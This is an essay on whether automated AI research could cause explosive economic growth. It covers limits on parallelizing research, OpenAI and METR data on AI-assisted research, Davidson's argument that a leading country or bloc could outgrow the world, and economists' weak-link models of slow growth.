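There are good reasons to doubt that β_H will stay at 0.2. That estimate comes from decades in which engineers kept shrinking transistors, which can't get smaller than atoms. Chip designers have also long relied on computers, so the number of researchers understates how quickly research effort grew. Counting those computers as effort would raise both β_H and the thresholds. And a better chip design adds nothing to AI labour until a factory can make it, which may require new equipment and years of work. The 20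 percent threshold for chip research is best read as a sign that chips matter a great deal, not as the exact point at which growth becomes explosive.

### Weak links in research

The condition above also assumes that tasks substitute for one another fairly easily. Under that assumption, if AI does half the work of a research project, each doubling of AI's productivity speeds up the project by a constant factor, however slowly people do the other half. Laboratory work often doesn't fit this assumption. For example, a program that designs a thousand drugs in an afternoon doesn't shorten the trials needed to test them.

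In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of tasks with weak links. Progress depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how badly slow tasks hold back the rest. In the model, a 1 percent improvement in AI speeds up progress by 1 percent times machines' share of research spending, or half a percent if machines account for half of spending. But as AI improves, its tasks become cheap and most of the money goes to the tasks that people still do, so each further improvement speeds up progress less.

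Suppose AI does half the tasks in a field at the same cost as people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If AI then becomes 100 times as cost-effective, Jones's formulas imply that progress speeds up 3.3-fold and machines' share of spending falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. Even infinitely cost-effective AI would speed up progress only fourfold if it still did half the tasks. With the 100-fold improvement, AI would have to do about 91 percent of all tasks for machines' share to return to 50 percent.

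With weak links, the *f* terms in the explosion condition fall as AI gets better at the tasks it already does and rise as it takes on new ones. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. That pace is hard to reach in chips and general technology, where many of the remaining tasks involve physical experiments. It is easier to reach in software research, where almost everything happens on a computer.

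### Whether research can be divided without limit

Even if AI could do every research task, a million AI researchers might not be a thousand times as useful as a thousand. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this assumption is implausible.

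A second identical car factory doubles the output of cars, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing of value, because everyone can already use what the first team discovered. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine the results.

Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could achieve this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to think of changes, make them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". Another example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). The effective research effort is the smaller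 of the effort available and the amount that this technology can put to use.

AI research has two bottlenecks of this kind. First, experiments take time because many steps in training a model depend on the result of the previous step. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but only technological advances, such as faster chips, shorten each one. Second, researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers each need a plan that doesn't duplicate the others, and they need to learn from each other's results.

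Trammell shows that no company could have enough chips to try every possible setting of an AI model's parameters at once and keep whatever works. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing all of them would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

Trammell distinguishes three cases, which fit into the feedback equation. Suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows in proportion to *S*^*p*. When *p* is below 1, this ceiling eventually takes effect, and the growth rate of *S* becomes *S*^(*p*−*β*) instead of *S*^(1−*β*). The last column assumes *β* = 0.5.

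| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows (*p* = 1) | Explosion as in the standard model | 71% as long |
| More slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier advances (*p* = 0.75) | Slower explosion | 84% as long |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth (*p* = 0.5) | Growth may be faster than today, but steady | Equally long |

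If the first doubling takes a year, the singularity arrives after about three and a half years in the top row and more than six in the middle row. It never arrives in the bottom row, even though *β* is the same in all three rows.

This weakens the usual inference from history. Trammell thinks the main limit on technology has usually been a shortage of researchers, not the difficulty of dividing up their work. We could then learn little from past data about how high the ceiling is, because research effort seldom grew fast enough to reach it. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, automating research on a fixed stock of chips won't cause explosive progress. If it has improved faster, we still need to know how quickly the technology for dividing up research can improve.

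There are also reasons to expect a high limit on how much automation could speed up research. Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects that switching from human to machine researchers could cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Research could also speed up without more researchers, because each AI researcher could become more intelligent and, unlike human staff, presumably wouldn't leave to found a competitor.

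Lack of diversity is currently a disadvantage for AI, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Future AI teams could be more varied than human ones, since developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and mainly doubts that existing models can predict when. They lack an estimate of how much research speeds up when more workers do it in parallel. Researchers could measure this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Hardly anyone has studied this. Limits on parallelization barely affect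 the capital-only model, since a second robot factory is useful even if it is identical to the first.

### How much AI research machines do now

AI already does much of the work inside the companies that build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its human research staff. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

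However, an agent's running time doesn't measure how much useful work it does. In over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a human had to intervene at least once, and very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than the year before.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs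 to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

In the explosion condition, f_S is the share of all software research that AI does. OpenAI's 46 percent measures success only on the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it would be a mistake to use it as f_S. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be due to better agents alone.

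A survey question in the same report comes closer to measuring what agents contribute. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep the agents. Taken literally, 60 people with agents would match 100 without, so agents are worth about as much as a two-thirds increase in staff. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents had got used to working with agents, but an increase of that size would be substantial, though still far from full automation.

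OpenAI reported in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AI would also have to do this well before the feedback loop could run without people.

If AI were already speeding up AI research, progress should be accelerating. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published data that seem to show such an acceleration. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely options. The data cover 13 models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Each was tested on OpenAI's own code, before the later training that turns it into an assistant.

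METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown.

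The break in the trend is large, but its cause is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power it could not exploit before. If so, the acceleration is mostly catching up and should fade. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but thinks any other has to be more convincing.

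Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without such training have gained 6 points a year. nostalgebraist points out in another LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's progress on this index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both accelerations may have come from reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted on a large scale later than OpenAI. Many people credit coding agents with Anthropic's acceleration, but OpenAI's came when agents were still too weak to help much.

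METR has since proposed that perplexity and the capability indices disagree because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text when they answer (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Perplexity doesn't capture that ability or, as Kaplan notes, anything a model learns in the later stage of training, when it practises solving problems and writing code. We can't tell from either measure how much of the progress came from AI doing research and how much from people and chips.

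The AI companies have better evidence, but they are reluctant to publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to its internal data. Researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it contained "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

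## The case that the leading country outgrows the rest of the world

If larger economies grew faster than smaller ones, an early lead would keep widening. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in August 2025 that full automation could cause this, and that one country could then outgrow all the others combined.

### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Davidson expects the feedback loops of full automation, in which output pays for more machine labour and more research, to make growth superexponential. A simple equation for growth of this kind is:

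*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so an economy ten times as large grows ten times as fast. As *t* approaches 1/(*kY*₀), the denominator approaches zero and output approaches infinity. An economy that starts growing at 3 percent a year reaches that point in 33 years.

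Suppose one economy produces 100 and another 50, they share neither goods nor technology, and each economy's annual growth rate is *k* times its output. If *k* is 0.0003, the larger starts out growing at 3 percent a year and the smaller at 1.5 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% | 50 | 1.5% | 67% |
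| 20 | 250 | 7.5% | 71 | 2.1% | 78% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30% | 91 | 2.7% | 92% |
| 33 | 10,000 | 300% | 99 | 3.0% | 99% |
| 33.3 | Infinite | Infinite | 100 | 3.0% | 100% |

The smaller economy has only doubled by the time the larger one's output becomes infinite. Most of the gap opens in the last few years. For the first 20 years, the larger economy's share rises by about half a percentage point a year, and an observer might not notice anything unusual.

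### What survives when growth has limits

Some limit would stop the larger economy before its output became infinite in year 33.3, but the argument doesn't depend on infinite output. Both economies follow the same path, with the smaller one 33 years behind because it takes that long to reach 100, where the larger one began. The delay stays the same, but the ratio between their outputs increases as growth speeds up. If the leader is *L* years ahead and output doubles every *D* years, the leader's output is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's.

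Davidson gives the example of a leader whose output is 50 percent larger than its rival's, about the gap between the United States and China at market exchange rates. At 3 percent annual growth, the leader is 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years and the rival is still 14 years behind, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. It will then produce 128 times as much as its rival and more than 99 percent of their combined output.

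That requires the leader to grow 128-fold within 14 years. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that land and energy leave room for roughly hundredfold growth at today's efficiency, which would be slightly too little. Once the leader reaches a limit, the follower starts to close the gap. If the limit is the same for both, the follower reaches it 14 years later and the lead is gone. Davidson accepts this, and thinks a leader could make its position permanent only by using the lead to take something its rivals could not later obtain, such as the resources of space.

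The equation favours the largest economy, which may not be the first to automate, but automating first does give a country a head start. If two countries are the same size and one starts growing this way three years before the other, it will be eight times as large as the other if output doubles every year, and 64 times as large if output doubles every six months.

China has the largest economy at purchasing power parity. Manufacturing may be a better guide than GDP to how fast a country could multiply robots and factories. Chinese manufacturing was about 60 percent larger than American manufacturing in 2024, according to World Bank figures reported in The Strategist's *US can't overcome manufacturing gap with China*.

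### Trade and the need for a majority

The argument so far assumes that each economy grows entirely from its own resources. But countries trade, so a small country can buy machines that it could never have developed alone. Davidson concludes that growth speeds up with the size of the trading bloc, not the size of the country.

The United States would be at a disadvantage if every country automated at the same time and the others traded with one another but not with it. If it started with 25 percent of world output, its output would have risen by only half by the time the rest of the world's became infinite.

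The United States also could not easily bargain for a larger share. Its share would shrink towards zero if it refused to trade, so it could not credibly threaten to do so. Davidson thinks the natural deal would split the gains so that every country's share stayed the same, and notes that a century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

Above 50 percent, the positions are reversed. A country or bloc with a majority could stop trading with everyone else and still outgrow them.

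However, crossing 50 percent only means the bloc's share starts to rise. By Davidson's equation, a bloc that starts out *R* times as large as the rest of the world and then grows *N*-fold ends up 1 + (*R* − 1) × *N* times as large as the rest. The table shows the resulting shares.

| Starting share | After growing 10-fold | After growing 100-fold | After growing 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 84% | 98% |
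| 60% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 73% | 95% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

A bloc that starts with 73 percent passes 99 percent after growing about 60-fold. To reach the same share, a bloc that starts with a bare majority would need to grow more than 2,000-fold, far more than Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold growth.

This matters because the bloc's existing majority is slim. At market exchange rates, Davidson puts its share of world output at 50.5 percent, made up of the United States (about 25 percent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5). At purchasing power parity, the European Union produces about 14 percent of world output, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). It and the United States together produce only about 29 percent, so the bloc falls well short of half.

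### From a quarter of world output to 70 percent

Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI could plausibly come to produce most of the world's output by itself, and points to Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 percent. The United States now produces one unit of output for every three produced elsewhere. If its output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, that ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and its share would be about 73 percent. The same growth would take China, which now produces about 20 percent, from 1:4 to 8:4, or two thirds.

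The British figures are a weak basis for this. They cover 400 years, the first 250 of them before industrialisation, so they include gains that had other causes. The rest of the world's economy was also about 99 times the size of Britain's at the start, so it could supply cotton and buy British cloth without becoming saturated. The United States would be selling to a world only three times its size. If it made eight times as many goods, their prices would probably fall, and its share of world output would rise less by value than by quantity.

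The result also depends on how output is measured. At purchasing power parity, the United States has 14.6 percent of world output, and an eightfold rise in its output would take that share to 58 percent. Britain's share peaked far below half, so its history can't show whether an already large economy could grow to dominate the world.

But the United States starts from a ratio of 1:3, so it needs only a threefold rise, not an eightfold one, to reach half of world output. That would take less than five years if it grew at 30 percent a year while everyone else grew at 3 percent, and about 17 years if it grew at 10 percent. The British analogy therefore matters less than how long the leader could grow explosively before others did the same.

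Davidson gives one reason why even a large technological lead might not give the United States a majority of world GDP. Most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries, and AI companies would earn more by selling their services to those factories than by leaving them idle. Much of the new production would then take place abroad. GDP counts output where it is produced, so this would hold down the American share even if American companies took a large part of the profits.

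### The cost of cutting off trade

A majority bloc can outgrow the others without trading with them, but only if it can make everything it needs. No country can do that today. Making advanced chips, for example, takes many steps in different countries and requires lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Without ASML, American engineers would have to rediscover much of what ASML's engineers know before they could produce more chips.

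Davidson considers a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. This would be a catastrophe now, since an economy growing at 2 percent a year would take 55 years to recover. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, or about three years under Davidson's equation, in which growth slows when output falls. Either way, a government that wanted dominance might accept the loss.

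The reply assumes that both sides lose equally, but they might not. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output. If its output falls by two thirds while everyone else's falls by half, each side is left with 20 percent of the original total, and the leader no longer has a majority. Whether the leader can withstand a break in trade therefore depends on which side finds the other's products harder to replace.

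A gradual separation would be less risky, and Davidson finds it especially plausible. The leader would keep trading while it built its own versions of the products it imports. Its output would grow more slowly than it could have, but would never fall.

The leader might not have to separate. If other countries believed that it could separate and still outgrow them, they might accept terms that let it outgrow them without separating. Both sides would avoid the temporary loss that separation causes, and the leader could still become dominant.

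That bargain would be hard to strike. Each side would have to negotiate as one, but a company that sells AI services abroad profits even if its customers learn to make the technology themselves. The leader's government would therefore have to restrict such sales. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar point out that the other countries could also threaten war, or threaten to withhold essential parts for making chips, to gain access to the leader's AI.

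### Why a winning bloc might split

If 51 percent of the world can outgrow the other 49 percent, a majority of the winners can later outgrow the rest. Davidson illustrates this with 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 outgrow the remaining 25, and the process can continue until only a few winners are left. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a world in which no group outgrew the others, since most of the early winners would lose later.

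Davidson gives four reasons why this might not stop them:

- People sometimes accept the risk. Those who stage coups also set a precedent that others can use against them.
- A shared ideology, such as democracy, could hold a bloc together if no smaller group within it had an equally strong cause.
- AI might make it possible for countries to bind themselves never to split again.
- If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

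Davidson finds the second and fourth most convincing. The fourth is strong, but it helps only a country with a majority of its own, and no country has one. The democratic bloc would have to rely on ideology, and its majority is so thin that any member could end it by leaving. If Canada left, the bloc's share would fall from 50.5 to 48.5 percent. Each member could therefore demand a lot in return for staying, including a share of the technology, which would make it harder for any one country to dominate the bloc.

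### Could one company outgrow the world?

Davidson also considers whether a single AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might gain one by automating its own research before its rivals, using the resulting lead to attract investment, and buying most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its competitors. Since AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, a company with this monopoly would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour.

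The company would still need factories and machines. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output of roughly $100 trillion. Even if the company spent $1 trillion a year, it could buy only a small part of that. It would have to build machines that built more machines, and own more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival matched its AI.

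Davidson assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before others catch up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $1 trillion × 2^9, or $512 trillion, which is more than the rest of the world has.

The argument depends almost entirely on the monthly doubling. Davidson and Binder both estimate that an automated economy would at first take about a year to double. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months, and reaching $400 trillion would take more than eight years, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. The $400 trillion target might be too high, because national figures for capital usually include houses, which don't help build robots. But even reaching $100 trillion in nine months would require a doubling every six weeks.

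Davidson at first thought such fast doubling unlikely, then became somewhat less sceptical because the company's nine months would begin after AI had improved itself a great deal, not when it first matched people. Much more capable AI might design machines that multiply much faster. Davidson still considers the scenario plausible but unlikely.

A company would have one advantage over a country. Its managers could refuse any sale that helped competitors catch up, whereas a government would have to impose that policy on thousands of firms. But the company would operate in a country whose government had an army. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is less likely than a state to end up ruling the world, because its government could monitor it and take control if it became too powerful.

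### Davidson's own doubts

Davidson calls the conclusions speculative. The main doubt is whether followers could quickly copy what the leader invents, which would shorten the delay between them and keep the leader from getting far ahead. Davidson is unsure how fast technology would spread after full automation, how hard a country would have to work to prevent this, and whether any country would make the effort.

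For the United States, that effort would mean shutting other democracies out of trade and making everyone, including Americans, poorer for a time. Davidson expects many Americans to object, but sees two ways it might happen anyway. The more likely is that the United States and its allies jointly exclude authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do with AI chips, in which case the winner would be a bloc rather than a country. The other is that a small group seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to control the economy.

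Davidson therefore argues that a leader with more than half of world output could probably outgrow everyone else if it were well coordinated, willing to give up some output in the short term and able to keep its technology from spreading. Davidson is "pretty unsure" whether copying would keep an American or American-led economy below 90 percent of world output.

### Other versions of the argument

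Others have reached similar conclusions on military grounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of even a year or two in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could be militarily decisive. He compared it to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. On this argument, the leading country only has to turn its AI into better weapons before its rivals do, even if it doesn't produce most of the world's output.

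Davidson and MacAskill connect the two routes in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation from January 2026. They discuss why a country with twice its rival's GDP could have a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Rich economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, so the larger country is, in a sense, where its rival will be in 30 years. If that is right, a country could dominate a single rival by producing two thirds of their combined output, and the 99 percent threshold would be far higher than necessary.

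However, a large economy is only weak evidence of advanced technology, because it may instead reflect a large population. Under full automation, output would depend less on population, so it might become a better guide to technology. Even then, a smaller country might deter a much larger one if its nuclear weapons could survive a first strike.

The same conversation covers why authoritarian governments might be able to build up industry faster. A country could then lose the race to AGI but win the race to build robots and factories. In a November 2026 discussion in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Davidson and Avi Parrack consider whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

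MacAskill and Hadshar consider a scenario in which AI improves itself so fast that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. Its systems might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing comparable AI. This is one of several possibilities they describe, including one in which competitors soon catch up and not much happens.

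The idea has also reached a wider audience. In a May 2026 interview on the British politics podcast The Rest Is Politics, MacAskill discussed whether AI could give China or the US 99 percent of the world's economic and military power (*Will AI Give China or the US Total Power?*, 2026).

The White House Council of Economic Advisers considered a milder version in January 2026, when it asked whether AI might cause a second "Great Divergence", historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) says the report is mainly about the growing divide between rich countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind. This divide could open up without any one country outgrowing the rest of the world, because many countries could pull ahead together,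 as they did the first time.

The Council of Economic Advisers mentions the possibility of explosive growth, citing a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth rises to 45 percent a year if AI can do every human task. But it leaves AI of that kind outside the scope of its report. Most of the other estimates it lists are for a one-off rise in output over about ten years, and range from about 1 to 45 percent. Even the highest of these would add less than 4 percentage points a year to growth.

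The United States reportedly ranks first on most measures of AI investment, performance and use, with China second and the European Union third, but the best models in different countries are close together. Seven countries had a model among the world's top 200 in late 2025, and Israel, the last of the seven, was 11 months behind the United States. If two economies started at the same size and doubled their output every year, an 11-month lead would leave the leader less than twice as large as the other. To reach 99 percent of their combined output with that lead, the leader would need to double its output about every seven weeks.

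## The case that remaining bottlenecks keep growth modest

Most economists don't expect output to double every few years, let alone every few weeks. Their main reason is weak links, the tasks that stay slow or costly after machines make others cheap. A builder with free design software, for example, still has to pour concrete and wait for it to set.

### How slow tasks hold back the rest

In Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development, published in 1993, the weakest part of a complicated process limits the whole. The usual illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals, or O-rings, brittle. Better engines could not have made up for a failed seal. Conversable Economist recounts that the accident partly inspired the theory.

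How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the others, firms increase their relative use of it by σ percent. When σ is zero, firms need tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame, and extra wheels are useless. When σ is below 1, output stays finite even if the supply of some tasks is unlimited, but when σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of a single task makes output infinite, which is hard to believe of any real economy.

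The case of σ = 0.5 is easy to picture, because tasks then combine like the stages of a job done one after another. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, two of which go on software. If the software takes no time at all, the job takes 98 hours, and the same team can do 100/98, or 1.02 times, as many jobs. In general, if tasks that make up a share *s* of output become unlimited, and the inputs to all other tasks stay fixed, output is multiplied by:

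1 / (1 − *s*)

For other values of σ, Jones and Tonetti raise this expression to the power σ/(1−σ).

| Share of output that becomes unlimited | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Unlimited supplies of half of what the economy produces would only double output. Raising that share from 90 to 99 percent, by contrast, would add 90 times today's output, ten times as much as all the automation before it. Nearly all the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, because until then they limit total output.

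These figures leave out part of the eventual gain because they assume everyone stays in their old job. If machines took over half of all tasks in an economy that had used only human labour, and the freed workers moved to the other half, output from those tasks would grow too. Total output would then rise fourfold at σ = 0.5, by the formula Erdil and Besiroglu use, and the extra income could pay for more machines.

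There is decent evidence that σ is below 1. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of business income that goes to computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3 to 3 percent since the dot-com boom. Firms bought far more computing, but its price fell even faster, as one would expect if computing can't easily replace the other things firms need. Studies of substitution between capital and labour also mostly find values below 1, and recent estimates range from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper bounds on σ, because firms also give machines new tasks when labour becomes more expensive, and the studies count that as substitution.

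### Why cheaper computing left growth near 2 percent

Charles Jones uses weak links, the tasks that limit output even when others speed up, to explain why vastly cheaper computing hardly changed the growth rate. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Many earlier inventions, such as better scientific instruments, also automated parts of research without raising the growth rate.

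Radiology shows the same thing within a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones points out that they do more than read scans, so automating one of their tasks can make the rest of their work more valuable. Drivers may fare worse, because a self-driving car could do all of an Uber driver's tasks. Even there, progress has been slow. More than 20 years have passed since self-driving cars raced across a desert in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

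In one of the essay's illustrative calculations, as Conversable Economist reports it, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. Spread over 20 years, that would add less than one percentage point a year to growth. The result implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2 between cognitive labour and other inputs. If σ were 0.5, GDP would double.

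Computers are a good precedent for AI that takes over some tasks, but not for AI that also decides what to compute. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti studied how quickly weak links disappear, using official figures on output, labour and capital for American private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017. In their model, a sector needs a fixed set of tasks, and firms do each one with people or machines, whichever costs less.

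Official figures don't show which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If that rate held, the share left to people would halve about every 40 years and take some 170 years to fall from 19 percent to 1 percent.

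Replacing a worker with a machine does not raise productivity by itself. A firm switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so its costs are the same immediately before and after. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker would hardly have improved. For example, a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

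This gives a simple way to split up total factor productivity growth:

productivity growth = improvement in people and everything else + capital's share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

For private business, the figures are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. The gap was 3.2 points in agriculture and 9.5 in the computer industry, and at least 3 in every sector. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth after 1950 if firms had automated no new tasks from then on. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little growth, because the remaining tasks would have limited it.

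The 3-point finding depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software it becomes negative. The figures have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more. In both drafts, they warn that the figures are preliminary.

### Simulated futures

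Jones and Tonetti then add research to the model. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and research improves machines, which leads to more automation. They run this loop at two speeds.

If machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, according to the March 2026 draft. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with steady growth, or 15 percent higher in Jones's slides from May 2026.

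In the faster simulation, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Jones calls this "Moore's Law everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In the May figures, growth starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 7.3 percent by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040, when income is about 3.2 times what steady growth would have produced. The American economy isn't on this path yet, since the simulation's starting rate is twice the growth the IMF forecasts for 2026.

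What happens in the long run depends on whether people keep some of the tasks.

| How far automation goes | Machines improve as in the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not within 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Growth explodes |
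| People keep 3% of tasks for ever | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |

The 0.5 percent in the bottom row is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their tasks. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, gives a date roughly two centuries from now for the top left cell.

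The long-run growth rate of 19 percent depends heavily on the assumed feedback strength of 0.95. A strength of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and 0.98 would give 49 percent. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, as the model assumes, growth explodes once the strength reaches 1. The simulations are therefore better evidence that growth would accelerate slowly than of the rate it would eventually reach.

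### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are much more optimistic about the technology and believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. They still think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet against growth of 15 percent or more in any year through 2033.

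They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then choosing a growth rate. Growth of only 4.7 percent a year would make people twice as rich by then, which sounds like a lot. Growth of 16.6 percent would make them ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

Moll and Imas show that an ordinary undergraduate growth model can produce explosive growth within a few years once machines replace workers. But they argue that rapid growth requires five assumptions to hold at once. They use these assumptions only to argue about timing, but some could also fail permanently.

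| Assumption | Effect if it fails |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy | A delay, unless some tasks can never be automated |
| People keep spending heavily on the things machines make | Possibly a permanent limit |
| Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | A delay if firms are slow to invest, longer if demand runs out |
| AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value | A setback, which could recur |
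| AI automates research, and technology improves explosively | Slower growth, but machines could still multiply |

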